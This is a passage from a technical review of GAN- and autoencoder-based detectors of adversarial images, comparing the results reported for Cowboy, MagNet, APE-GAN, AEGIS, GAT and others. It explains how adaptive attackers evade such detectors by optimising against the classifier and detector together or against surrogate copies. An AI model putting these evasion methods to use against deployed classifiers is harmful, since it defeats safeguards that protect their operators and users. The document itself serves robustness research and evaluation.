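A detector in front of a deployed classifier has less room for error than a filter on training data, because rejecting an input means refusing someone's request. Researchers have tested GANs and autoencoders in this role since 2017, mostly against a few standard attacks that use the classifier's gradient and are not designed to evade the detector.

The simplest of these is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

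$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the classifier's loss for the true class $y$, so every pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the perturbation limit after each one. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, and lets the attacker set how confident the classifier should be in that answer. All three attacks can be untargeted, where any wrong class will do, or targeted at a class the attacker chooses. FGSM is the quickest, but it usually needs a larger change than Carlini–Wagner, which makes it easier to detect.

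### An unmodified discriminator

Santhanam and Grnarova trained a GAN on clean images and used its discriminator to detect attacked ones. Their defence, Cowboy, also uses the GAN to clean the images it flags. They tested five attacks, including FGSM and PGD, on four datasets: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. In every combination, the discriminator tended to score attacked images lower than real ones. Images from attacks that reduced the classifier's accuracy more tended to get lower scores. On house numbers, the average scores of real and attacked images already differed early in the GAN's training, so the method may not need an especially good GAN.

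The paper only plots these scores and gives no false positive rate, false negative rate or AUROC. A detector can be poor even if attacked images score lower on average. Suppose the clean and attacked scores both follow bell curves of the same width, with averages one standard deviation apart. If the threshold is the average attacked score, as Santhanam and Grnarova suggest, the detector misses half of the attacks and still rejects 16% of clean images. Its AUROC is 0.76. The real gaps may be wider, but some clean CIFAR-10 photographs also got low scores. Santhanam and Grnarova looked at a sample of these and noticed patches and unnatural artefacts, which may explain the low scores, but the photographs are still false alarms.

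The main text doesn't give the perturbation budget either. In the Cowboy experiments, FGSM cut the digit classifier's accuracy from 97% to 12%. When Vacanti and Van Looveren attacked a different digit classifier with FGSM, a shift of 0.1 per pixel left accuracy at 91%, and a shift of 0.3 reduced it to 17%. If the two classifiers were about equally robust, the Cowboy attacks on digits were large and therefore relatively easy to detect.

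Wang and colleagues tested f-AnoGAN, an ordinary GAN detector that was originally built for medical images and ignores the class that the classifier predicts. They measured the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates up to 20%, because nobody would run a detector at a higher rate. Dividing that area by its maximum, 0.2, gives the average share of attacks caught over that range. Guessing would catch 10%. f-AnoGAN caught between 44% and 50% of attacks on digits, depending on the attack, but only 28% or 29% on CIFAR-10. In the bell-curve example above, the figure would be about 36%. So attacked photographs can score lower than clean ones on average, as in the Cowboy plots, and still be very hard to pick out.

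### Checking the image against its predicted class

Wang and colleagues' own detector takes the classifier's prediction into account. They trained an auxiliary classifier GAN on clean, labelled images. Its generator draws an image of a requested class, and its discriminator has two outputs: the usual score $D(x)$ and a probability $p_D(c|x)$ for each class $c$. If the classifier under attack predicts class $\hat{c}$, this gives three statistics:

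$$S_R = D(x), \qquad S_C = p_D(\hat{c}\,|\,x), \qquad S_g = \min_z \|x - G(z|\hat{c})\|^2$$

$S_R$ is the ordinary discriminator score. $S_C$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the classifier's predicted class. $S_g$ is the smallest reconstruction error that the generator can reach when generating an image of that class. The main detector adds the logarithms of $S_R$ and $S_C$ and flags an image if the sum is low.

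The next table gives the average share of attacks caught at false positive rates up to 20%. The ranges cover FGSM and two versions of Carlini–Wagner, one with low and one with high confidence in the wrong class. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and ADA is an earlier detector that models the classifier's hidden layers without a GAN.

| Detector | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
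|---|---|---|---|
| f-AnoGAN | 44–50% | 28–29% | 26–33% |
| ADA | 86–91% | 80–89% | 66–69% |
| Reconstruction error for the predicted class ($S_g$) | 76–81% | 9–13% | not tested |
| Discriminator with the predicted class ($S_R$ and $S_C$) | 93–99% | 91–95% | 75–79% |
| All three statistics | 95–98% | 81–91% | not tested |

Forcing the generator to draw the predicted class was meant to expose even tiny attacks. This worked fairly well on digits. On CIFAR-10 it did about as well as guessing, because the generator could not redraw clean photographs accurately either. The method was also slow, taking 12.9 seconds to search for the best reconstruction of one photograph, compared with 0.002 seconds for a pass through the discriminator.

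The discriminator did much better, but perhaps not because it came from a GAN. $S_C$ compares the class outputs of the classifier under attack and the discriminator, which learned the same classes from the same images. An attack built for one network may not cause another to make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues also used the discriminator to relabel the attacks it had caught, and on CIFAR-10 it gave the right class for 82% to 84% of them. Defense-GAN, which classifies a reconstruction, was right for 21% to 38%. The caught attacks are a favourable sample for the discriminator, since it catches an attack largely when its class differs from the classifier's, but most of them evidently did not work on it. The results don't separate $S_R$ from $S_C$, and Wang and colleagues did not test an ordinary second classifier in place of the discriminator, so most of the improvement may come from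 having a second classifier.

Two features of the test also favour this detector. First, the test used only clean images that the classifier labelled correctly. The classifier's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet was 61%, so the test left out about 39% of clean images, those on which the discriminator would be most likely to disagree with the classifier and raise a false alarm. Second, the attacks aimed at random classes. A photograph of a cat that the classifier labels a truck is probably easier to flag than one it labels a dog, and an attacker who only wants an error can aim for a similar class.

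### Reconstruction with capsules

Qin, Frosst and colleagues had earlier tried to detect attacks by rebuilding the input from the classifier's own features, in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019). They used a capsule network, which ends in a group of units, called a capsule, for each class. Each capsule outputs numbers describing the object's attributes, such as its pose. A small decoder tries to rebuild the image from the winning capsule's numbers, with all the others set to zero. If the classifier is wrong about the class, the decoder has to work from the wrong capsule, so the reconstruction error should be large. Unlike the GAN's generator, the decoder doesn't require a search for its input.

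They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 5% of clean validation images. They also built a version of the method for a conventional network by dividing its last hidden layer into one group of units per class. The table gives the share of all attempted attacks that both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. The attacks were untargeted, and the PGD budget was 0.3 per pixel for digits and 0.1 for the other two datasets.

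| Images | PGD, capsule network | PGD, conventional network | Carlini–Wagner, capsule network | Carlini–Wagner, conventional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0% | 0% | 19% | 28% |
| Clothing | 51% | 24% | 68% | 72% |
| House numbers | 68% | 89% | 94% | 90% |

The zeros for digits are impressive, since PGD changed the classifier's answer in at least 99% of cases. But that budget was very large, and on the other datasets most of the rates are too high for the detector to be of much use. The budget of 0.1 for house numbers, which are real colour photographs, is about three times the usual one for CIFAR-10, so even these results come from a fairly easy test. Qin and colleagues blame the Euclidean distance, a poor measure of visual similarity for colour images. They expect further trouble with photographs that have backgrounds, because a decoder that receives information only about the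 main object is unlikely to rebuild the rest.

Making the reconstruction depend on the predicted class mostly improved detection. When the decoder of the conventional network received the whole hidden layer instead of one group, the share of undetected Carlini–Wagner attacks on digits rose from 28% to 63%. On house numbers the same change made little difference, because nearly all attacks went undetected either way.

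### Comparing predictions instead of pixels

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nowhere to Hide*, trained a shallow autoencoder on clean data and used its reconstruction error to detect large perturbations. Small perturbations barely affect that error, so for these the detector compares the classifier's predictions before and after the image passes through the autoencoder, which should filter out the perturbation and so change the prediction.

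Vacanti and Van Looveren compare only predictions, and they train the autoencoder to match predictions rather than pixels. Their attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. Against Carlini–Wagner, AUROC was 0.999 on digits, about 0.98 on clothing and 0.93 on CIFAR-10. Against SLIDE, an attack that concentrates its changes on the most sensitive pixels, AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.89. They used the full test set, including the clean images that the classifier got wrong, so their evaluation was stricter in that respect than Wang and colleagues'.

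They compared their training objective with ordinary reconstruction error. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the accuracy of a strong CIFAR-10 classifier to 0%. Rebuilding the attacked images first raised it to 80% with their autoencoder, but only to 17% with one trained on reconstruction error. They argue that the second autoencoder copies its input so closely that it preserves the attack. But accuracy with this autoencoder was between 16% and 17% under every attack they tried, weak or strong, so there may be a different explanation. Both autoencoders compressed each photograph to 40 numbers, and the classifier may have been unable to recognise the blurry copies, attacked or not. Measuring the classifier's accuracy on clean photographs rebuilt in the same way would help to decide between the two explanations. The experiment shows that the new objective works better with such a short code,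 but not that attacks generally survive reconstruction.

Both this detector and the capsule network also reacted to images damaged without an attacker. Vacanti and Van Looveren tried CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, blur and other common defects. Damaged images that the classifier now got wrong scored, on average, 2.9 to 5.9 times as high as those whose predictions had not changed. Qin and colleagues' capsule network misread 92% of digits with altered contrast, and its detector flagged every error, but it missed about 40% of the errors on blurred digits. Detecting ordinary damage may be as valuable to an operator as detecting attacks, because such damage doesn't change to evade the detector.

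### Autoencoders with a prior

None of these detectors is an adversarial autoencoder (AAE) as Makhzani and colleagues defined it, not even Vacanti and Van Looveren's, despite its name in Alibi Detect. Published tests of a true AAE on adversarial examples seem to be very rare. Beggel and colleagues tested an AAE on images of the wrong class, and those results don't carry over to images with small, deliberate changes. The evidence for using AAEs against attacks therefore comes from related models.

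The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks With Mutual Information Neural Estimation* may be the closest in construction. Its training uses a pair of autoencoders to give an image and its attacked version similar codes, although the classifier under attack represents them differently. Training also matches the codes to a prior, much as an AAE does. But this is only one of several training goals, and only the encoder is kept afterwards, so the detector cannot use reconstruction error. Good results with it would therefore be weak evidence for the two signals that Beggel and colleagues used.

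*Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) uses two signals similar to those above, but has no discriminator. It trains autoencoders on the classifier's hidden layers rather than on images, and scores an input by its reconstruction error and the norm of its code vector. The norm is close to the likelihood signal of an AAE with a Gaussian prior. Like *GeoDetect*, the method works on internal features, which avoids the problem of tiny pixel changes.

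A variational autoencoder is the closest model to an AAE in how it rejects inputs. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Losalka and Black, 2018) gave each class its own bell curve in code space and predicted the class whose curve was nearest to the image's code. It rejected an image if the code was too far from the centre of the predicted class or if the reconstruction error was too large. An attacker therefore has to keep the image close to the original while moving its code into another class's region, where the decoder will draw an object of that class. The thresholds rejected only 1.8% of clean digit images and 2.6% of clean house-number images.

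With FGSM on digits, the error rate never rose above 3.9% at any attack size, because larger attacks led to more rejections. The model also rejected every image from PGD and a related attack, on digits, house numbers and a set of photographs of 100 objects. Ghosh and colleagues used the default settings of an attack library and don't state the attack sizes, so it is hard to say why their model rejected every attack on house numbers while the capsule network missed most of them. One of their experiments supports the concern about blur. When they let the amount of random noise in the encoder vary, instead of keeping it fixed as they normally do, the reconstructions became blurrier, the rejection threshold had to rise, and the model rejected far fewer attacks. AAE reconstructions of photographs are also blurry, so an AAE might have the same problem.

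### Discriminators trained on labelled attacks

The detectors above need no examples of attacks, which is supposed to be their main advantage. The GAN stage of a more recent system, *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026), does need them. Its discriminator learns from 100,000 clean Tiny-ImageNet images and 100,000 attacked ones, using an ordinary classification loss and labels for six categories: clean, FGSM, PGD, patches, geometric changes such as rotation, and "functional" attacks that alter features such as texture. The system also has a generator, but the paper describes no role for it in detection, so the discriminator is closer to a supervised classifier than to the discriminators of earlier work.

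The system then makes ten altered copies of each image, for example by flipping, blurring or compressing it, and measures how much the classifier's predictions and internal features vary between the copies. It passes five such measurements to a final classifier, which returns one of the six categories and an estimate of its uncertainty.

At its chosen threshold, the GAN stage caught 89.6% of attacks and wrongly rejected 3.8% of clean images. The whole system had an AUROC of 92.1%, which fell to 87.5% without the GAN stage. Boughdiri and colleagues also report a precision of 93.4% for the GAN stage, which would normally mean that 93.4% of its alarms were real attacks, but this doesn't fit the other figures. The test set had 10,000 clean images and 50,000 attacked ones, so those rates give 44,800 correct alarms and 380 false ones, a precision of 99.2%. With equal numbers of clean and attacked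 images, as in the validation set, precision would be 95.9%. A precision of 93.4% would require about three attacks for every five clean images, and none of the paper's data splits has that ratio. The figure may be an average over the six categories, in which mistaking one attack for another would count as an error, but they don't say so.

The description of the system also has gaps. In the published algorithm, the final decision depends only on the five measurements, not on the discriminator's output. Removing the discriminator therefore couldn't change the result, yet the paper reports that it lowered AUROC by 4.6 points. Elsewhere the paper describes the discriminator as a filter that rejects images early, which would explain the drop. It also states that the final classifier was trained only on clean images, but a classifier can't learn to name five kinds of attack from clean images alone.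 The comparison with and without the GAN stage is the paper's best evidence that the discriminator is useful, but it's unclear exactly what Boughdiri and colleagues compared.

A detector trained on labelled attacks may also do worse on other attacks. The system's AUROC averaged 91.8% over the five kinds of attack used in training, ranging from 88.3% for geometric changes to 96.1% for FGSM. It was 86.5% for PGD combined with rotation and scaling, which was not very new to the discriminator because it had trained on PGD and geometric changes separately. For several attacks outside the training set, including Carlini–Wagner, it was about 84% to 86%. Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in a different supervised detector. When they trained it on either FGSM or Carlini–Wagner and tested it on the other, it caught 69% to 74% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at low false positive rates, while their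 own discriminator caught 91% to 95% without training on any attack.

Boughdiri and colleagues use "white-box" to mean that the attacker has full access to the classifier. None of their tests attacks the discriminator or the later stages, and they list adaptive attacks among the remaining risks.

### One attack in 10,000 inputs

Five out of six images in the AEGIS test set are attacks. A rate of one attack in 10,000 inputs may be more typical of real systems. At that rate, the GAN stage would wrongly reject about 3.8% of the 9,999 clean inputs, or 380, and would have an 89.6% chance of catching the single attack. That is about 424 false alarms for every attack caught, so about one in 425 alarms would be a real attack.

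Most of the other detectors would do worse at the thresholds their developers used. The capsule network's false positive rate of 5% would produce 500 false alarms per attack. Wang and colleagues set the rate at 14% in their white-box test, which would produce 1,400.

Catching more attacks would hardly help, because even a perfect catch rate would leave 380 false alarms for each attack caught. The GAN stage's false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for it to raise only one false alarm per caught attack. The test set, with 10,000 clean images, is too small to confirm such a rate. A detector that good would make about one error on those images on average, and even if it made none, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, or three false alarms per caught attack.

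Whether 380 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each one. Boughdiri and colleagues give the example of a slow self-driving shuttle that brakes or stops when it rejects a camera image. If the shuttle checked ten images a second, a false rejection rate of 3.8% would produce a false alarm about every three seconds. Consecutive images are similar, so the alarms would probably come in clusters, but the shuttle would still brake or stop too often to be practical. A website that responds to an alarm by running a slower second check could easily tolerate the same rate.

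### When developers attack their own detectors

Four of these teams also tested an attacker who knew about the defence. Their results show how far the figures for fixed attacks can be from the worst case.

The attack by Qin and colleagues alternates between changing the image to increase the classifier's loss and changing it to reduce the reconstruction error for whichever class the network now predicts. Vacanti and Van Looveren let the attacker use the gradients of both the classifier and the autoencoder. In the table, a higher undetected share or a lower AUROC is worse for the defender.

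| Detector and images | Measure | Fixed attack | Attack that uses the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues' capsule network, digits | PGD undetected | 0% | 38% |
| Qin and colleagues' capsule network, clothing | PGD undetected | 51% | 76% |
| Qin and colleagues' capsule network, house numbers | PGD undetected | 68% | 98% |
| Vacanti and Van Looveren, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, Carlini–Wagner | 0.93 | 0.77 |
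| Vacanti and Van Looveren, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, SLIDE | 0.89 | 0.73 |

The conventional network in Qin and colleagues' tests did even worse, going from 0% to 88% on digits. Qin and colleagues reply that many of the undetected images for the capsule network look like the attacker's target class, so a person might misread them too. On clothing, for example, the attack could turn an ankle boot into a sandal or a sneaker but hardly ever into anything else. This is a fair point about what counts as an adversarial example, and it suggests that the capsule network relies on features closer to those people use. But they show sample images without measuring how many look like the target class, and they acknowledge that some do not.

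Vacanti and Van Looveren's attack aimed to make the classifier mislabel the rebuilt image, not to evade the detector directly, and it succeeded almost every time. The classifier's accuracy on the attacked images themselves stayed above 90%. Their system uses the rebuilt image only when the detector raises an alarm, so this attack causes an error mainly when the detector catches it. If the system rejected flagged images instead of repairing them, the attack would achieve little more than a rejection. A more dangerous attack would push the original and the rebuilt image towards the same wrong class, so that the two predictions agreed and the detector's score stayed low. The white-box AUROCs don't measure the detector's performance against that attack.

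They also report that replacing the autoencoder with a version from earlier in its training raised accuracy on the rebuilt images from almost 0% to 68% against Carlini–Wagner and 74% against SLIDE. They propose combining several such versions. But the attacker in this test had optimised against only one version, so this is another test against a fixed attack, with a different defence.

Wang and colleagues attacked their discriminator on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images by adding its two outputs to the attacker's objective. They plotted the results without giving numbers. Almost no attack both fooled the classifier and escaped detection when the attacker ignored the detector, but every attack did when the attacker took the detector into account and had no limit on the size of the change. Between these extremes, the attacker needed a larger change and more steps than it takes to fool the classifier alone.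 The printed objective has the wrong sign, because following it would reduce the discriminator's scores, and the detector flags low scores. The attack could hardly have succeeded that way, so the mistake is probably in the formula and not in the experiment. Wang and colleagues also note that the attack takes hundreds of steps while detection takes one pass through the network, but this does little to protect the defender, since an attacker may need only one success.

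Ghosh and colleagues report the best result. They attacked their model with full knowledge of its encoder, decoder and thresholds. They used 100 images from each of the ten classes and targeted every other class, for 9,000 attempts each on digits and house numbers. The model either classified each attacked image correctly or rejected it. This is hard to believe for house numbers, because the model misclassifies 4.6% of clean images even with its thresholds. It should have misclassified about 46 of 1,000 random images without any attack, unless Ghosh and colleagues left such images out or counted only errors that reached the target class. Their attack also penalized large changes but set no fixed limit on them. Without a limit, an attacker can turn a 2 into a genuine 6, which the model should accept, so 9,000 failures in a row probably mean that the search was weak.

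An attacker who can use the detector's gradient can still run any standard attack, so knowledge of the detector can't lower the best available success rate. Bad results against fixed attacks are therefore conclusive. A capsule network that misses 68% of standard PGD attacks on house numbers will miss at least as many of the best attacks within the same budget. Good results put an upper limit on robust accuracy, and they estimate how the detector would perform against people who run a standard attack tool without knowing about it. Such attackers may well be common, but the estimate doesn't apply to anyone who learns of the detector and trains a copy to practise on. Testing more fixed attacks does little to show how the detector would perform against that kind of attacker. AEGIS was tested against at least nine kinds of fixed attack, none of which searched for images that its detector scores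 as clean.

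## Tests by attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows about a detector can treat it and the classifier as one network. If there are ten classes, this network can output any of them or "reject", and the attacker succeeds if it outputs any of the nine wrong classes. Meng and Chen accept that this applies to their own defence, MagNet. They reason that adding a detector to a classifier produces a new classifier, which must have adversarial examples unless its answers match human judgement on almost every possible image. If the detector is a neural network, an attacker can find these examples using the gradients of both the detector and the classifier.

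A detector's good score against a fixed attack doesn't limit its error rate against an attacker who knows how it works. Suppose a million small changes to an image would fool the classifier, and the detector flags all but 1,000 of them. An attack that ignores the detector finds one of the million more or less at random, so it is caught 99.9% of the time. An attacker who knows the detector can search for the other 1,000 and needs to find only one. Robust accuracy depends on whether any undetected changes exist, and the fixed-attack score only estimates how common they are.

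Some researchers fix a perturbation budget and count the successful attacks. Others let the attack make as large a change as it needs, which should always succeed eventually, and report the average size of the change alongside the average for an unprotected classifier. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, shifting every colour value by the usual budget of 8/255 gives a Euclidean change of 1.74.

### Ten detectors from 2017

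Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. They considered three attackers: one who doesn't know there is a detector; one who knows everything about it, including its parameters; and one who knows how the defender trained it but has neither the parameters nor the exact training data.

Carlini and Wagner used their own attack, which is stronger than the quick ones in most of the original tests. As a result, six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers believed, even against the attacker who didn't know about them. None withstood the attacker with full knowledge. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped noticeably only on simple images. The table gives examples, with average changes measured by Euclidean distance.

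| Detector | Images | Attacks caught when the attacker ignores it | Average change needed, without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Digits | 98.5% | 2.05 and 2.26 |
| Separate network trained on attacked images | Digits | 98% | 2.05 and 2.31 |
| Network that reads the classifier's hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false positives | 0.169 and 0.227 |
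| Disagreement between randomly thinned copies of the classifier | Digits | 75% | 2.05 and 3.68 |
| Disagreement between randomly thinned copies of the classifier | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 and 1.1 |

The detector with the extra class caught 98.5% of the attacks made without regard to it but none of those designed to evade it, which had to change the image only about 10% more. The randomised detector was the hardest to evade. On photographs, however, evading it still took a change of only 1.1, which is well below the usual budget, and Carlini and Wagner describe the changes as imperceptible.

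Detectors that used a second neural network were the least effective, and a GAN discriminator is also a second neural network. Unlike those detectors, it has never trained on attacked images, but that is no obvious reason for it to resist attacks better. Wang and colleagues' discriminator also failed every time when attackers knew about it and could make changes of any size.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped little. When Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of the extra-class detector on different images, 98% of the attacks they built for the copy also worked on the original. These attacks changed the images by 5.3 on average, compared with 5.1 for the same kind of attack on an unprotected classifier.

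Two of the ten detectors are related to GANs or autoencoders, though none is a GAN or an ordinary autoencoder. One of the two compresses each digit to its main components, the directions in which the images vary most, and maps it back to an image before classification. A fully trained linear autoencoder does the same thing. Carlini and Wagner found that a convolutional classifier with this step was no more robust than one without it.

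The other related method uses features from the classifier's last hidden layer to estimate how densely the training data fill the region around an input, and rejects inputs from sparse regions. On CIFAR-10, the attacked image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time, even though the attacker was ignoring the detector. This is the opposite of what the off-manifold hypothesis predicts, at least for these features. The method did much better on digits, where an attacker who knew about the detector needed an average change of 3.81, large enough for people to start noticing.

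Digits also have an unusual feature that makes detectors look better than they are. Another of the ten methods relies on attacked digits differing from clean ones in their least important components. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border, which is almost always blank in clean digits and slightly grey in attacked ones. They found no such difference on CIFAR-10. An autoencoder or discriminator trained on digits could easily learn the same cue, which would help it only against careless attackers.

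The first informed attack on the randomised detector failed because the detector still caught 60% of the attempts. The attackers found that their objective was hard to optimise, replaced it, and succeeded 98% of the time. A developer who had stopped after the first attack could honestly have reported that the detector resisted an adaptive attack.

### MagNet and APE-GAN

MagNet, which was not one of the ten, combines detectors with a repairing autoencoder called the "reformer". Meng and Chen designed the detectors to handle images far from the training data and the reformer to handle those close to it. The CIFAR-10 version has two more detectors, which compare the classifier's probabilities before and after the image passes through an autoencoder. Meng and Chen trained MagNet without using attacked images or modifying the classifier.

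Against attackers who knew only the classifier, MagNet rejected or correctly classified at least 92% of attacked digits and 76% of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs under each of ten attacks. Accuracy on clean images fell from 99.4% to 99.1% for digits and from 90.6% to 86.8% for photographs. When the attacker required more confidence in the wrong answer, the images moved farther from the data, so the reformer repaired fewer of them and the detectors caught more. At intermediate confidence levels, neither part was at its best, but accuracy on photographs stayed above 80%.

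Meng and Chen did not claim that MagNet could withstand an attacker with full knowledge, and every attack they aimed directly at the reformer succeeded. They proposed training many different autoencoders and picking one at random for each session or image, much as a cipher relies on a secret key. An attacker who knew everything except the parameters would then have to fool all of them at once. In their test, this raised accuracy from 0% to 80%.

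The analogy with keys holds only if an attack built for one autoencoder rarely works on another. During training, Meng and Chen penalised the autoencoders for resembling each other, but they offered only experiments, and no theory, to show that this was enough. Knowing one key of a good cipher reveals nothing about the others, but MagNet's autoencoders all learn the same task from the same images, so there is reason to expect that an attack on one will often work on the others.

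Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, gave the attacker exactly the knowledge that Meng and Chen had allowed. They trained 32 autoencoders, found images that fooled all of them, and tested those images on a defender that used 16 other autoencoders.

| Defence | Attacker's knowledge | Images | Success | Average change, without and with the defence |
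|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | Everything except the defence's parameters | Digits | 99% | 1.64 and 2.25 |
| MagNet | Everything except the defence's parameters | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 and 0.45 |
| APE-GAN | Everything | Digits | 100% | 2.04 and 2.17 |
| APE-GAN | Everything | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 and 0.72 |

A change of 0.45 to a CIFAR-10 photograph equals about 2/255 per colour value, a quarter of the usual budget. The published MagNet code covered only digits, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the CIFAR-10 version from its description, and their copy may differ in some details. The result for digits, which used the developers' code, is nearly as bad for MagNet.

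MagNet can fail even when the attacker doesn't know about it. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that MagNet stops the Carlini–Wagner attack but not a different fixed attack, in which the size of the change is measured by its sum over all pixels. Meng and Chen had tested MagNet against ten other attacks, but testing against a list of attacks does little to guarantee that a defense will stop others.

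APE-GAN, the other defence in the table, repairs images but doesn't reject any. Its generator learns to turn an attacked image, instead of random noise, into a clean one, while a discriminator evaluates the result. Its developers trained it on FGSM attacks and claimed it worked against many others. Carlini and Wagner defeated it with a standard attack on the generator and classifier together. On average, the repaired images were about a third farther from the originals than the attacked images were, so the generator was amplifying the attack.

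### The 2020 review of thirteen defences

After these results, developers began to attack their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences, giving the attacker full knowledge of each defence and limiting perturbations to the size for which its developers had claimed robustness. They found stronger attacks on all thirteen, and the developers of twelve replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

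The reviewers describe nearly all of the thirteen papers as having included an adaptive test, but by their own account of the individual papers, at least four had none. The review is usually taken to show that even adaptively tested defences fail, but at most nine of the papers can support that conclusion.

Five of the thirteen reject inputs, and one of those five, a "generative classifier", is based on the variational autoencoder. It runs an image through several encoders and decoders, computes a likelihood score for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. It rejects the image if the pattern of scores is unusual. None of the thirteen is a GAN discriminator or an AAE.

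The generative classifier's developers had attacked all of its parts at once. As in Ghosh and colleagues' tests, the attack failed even with very large changes to the images, which suggests a weak search. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms in each class score had much influence on the answer. An attack on that term alone fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 20% of the attacked digits and 10% of the attacked photographs, although the attack wasn't designed to evade it. A version that was also designed to evade the detector reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1%, at a budget of 8/255.

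On CIFAR-10 the generative classifier models the features that an ordinary image network extracts, rather than the pixels themselves. The successful attack gave one image the features of another from a different class, so everything computed from those features, including the likelihoods, looked normal. This is a problem for detectors that work on internal features. An adversarial change is larger in those features than in the pixels, which helps against a fixed attack, but an attacker who knows the detector can steer the change toward features that the density model rates as likely for clean images.

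Two more of the detectors add random noise to an image and check how the classifier's answers change, assuming that the answers are less stable for attacked images. The accuracy of one fell to 0% on CIFAR-10, and that of the other fell below 1% on both CIFAR-10 and larger photographs. The final stage of AEGIS relies on a similar assumption. A fourth detector, for speech, compares the transcript of part of a recording with the transcript of the whole. The attack evaded it every time, and the median change to the audio rose only from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536.

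Tramèr and colleagues also suggest that readers of such papers compare the attack designed for the defence with one that ignores it. The designed attack should almost always do clearly better. If the two do about equally well, the designed attack is probably poor.

### One detector per class

The fifth detector in the review is the one that the reviewers expected to survive. Yin, Kolouri and Rohde (2019), in *GAT*, short for generative adversarial training, trained a separate detector $d_k$ for each class $k$. The detector should output 1 for clean images of its class and 0 for images of any other class, even after an attacker has changed them in the worst allowed way:

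$$\max_{d_k} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in k}\big[\log d_k(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \notin k}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \log\big(1 - d_k(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

This is the GAN objective with the generated sample $G(z)$ replaced by $x + \delta$, where $x$ is a real image of another class and $\delta$ is the change that most raises the detector's score. GAT finds $\delta$ by a new search against the current detector at every training step and has no generator network.

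The substitution addresses two of the theoretical problems with discriminators. GAT's fakes can move only a distance of $\epsilon$ from an image of the wrong class, so if the classes are farther apart than that, the fakes can't match the real data as a perfect generator's would, and a perfect detector can still tell the two apart. GAT also penalises high scores everywhere within $\epsilon$ of the training images from other classes, where the ordinary GAN objective may leave the score undefined. It doesn't control scores around new images in this way, and Yin and colleagues saw a clear gap between training and test performance at the larger $\epsilon$ they tried on photographs.

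They used the detectors in two ways. In the "integrated" version, an ordinary classifier predicts a class, and that class's detector accepts or rejects the image. In the "generative" version, the system predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score, but rejects the image if that score is too low.

Yin and colleagues first attacked each detector separately, with full knowledge of it. On digits, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, AUROC was above 0.99 for all ten detectors. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, it ranged from 0.79 for cats to 0.96 for cars. An ordinary discriminator would be expected to do much worse. When they altered an image to raise a detector's score, without a tight limit on the changes, recognisable features of the detector's class appeared, which suggests that the detectors rely on some of the features people use.

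Yin and colleagues also measured how much an attacker must change an image to get past the generative version when it accepts 95% of clean images. The average was 5.65 for the best digit model and 1.5 for CIFAR-10, compared with 3.68 and 1.1 for the randomised detector from 2017, the best figures they knew of. The density-based detector's 3.81 would have been a slightly tougher comparison for digits. However, Carlini and Wagner's attacks had to produce a chosen class, while these only had to produce any wrong one, so the comparison is, if anything, unfair to GAT. Yin and colleagues chose their CIFAR-10 models by their performance on the test images, and acknowledge that they therefore can't claim the same results on new ones.

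A side experiment shows that a detector can overfit to the attack used in its training. Two detectors for the same class were trained with a perturbation limit of 2/255, one against a search that took small steps and the other against a search with steps twice as large. The second looked better at first, with an AUROC of 0.997 compared with 0.987. Against a search with much smaller steps, the first scored 0.989 and the second 0.885.

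Tramèr and colleagues write that the developers "seemed to have done everything right". The detectors were simple, and Yin and colleagues had attacked them both separately and as part of the full system. The weakness was in the attack on the full system. It tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although only the one for the predicted class matters, and so wasted much of a limited budget. With full knowledge and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a better-aimed attack gave these results:

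| Version of GAT | Accuracy under the developers' attack | Accuracy under the reviewers' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated, with 5% false positives | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

Attacks weakened GAT, but its 37% is still far above the generative classifier's 1%, which shows that training against worst-case changes gives a detector real robustness. However, 37% is slightly below what ordinary adversarial training achieves with a single classifier that rejects nothing, and far below the 79% that Tramèr's slow detector could reach at the same budget, so GAT gained little or nothing from being able to reject images. A footnote on the first page of Yin and colleagues' paper directs readers to the review for a thorough evaluation.

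### Redrawing the image from its label

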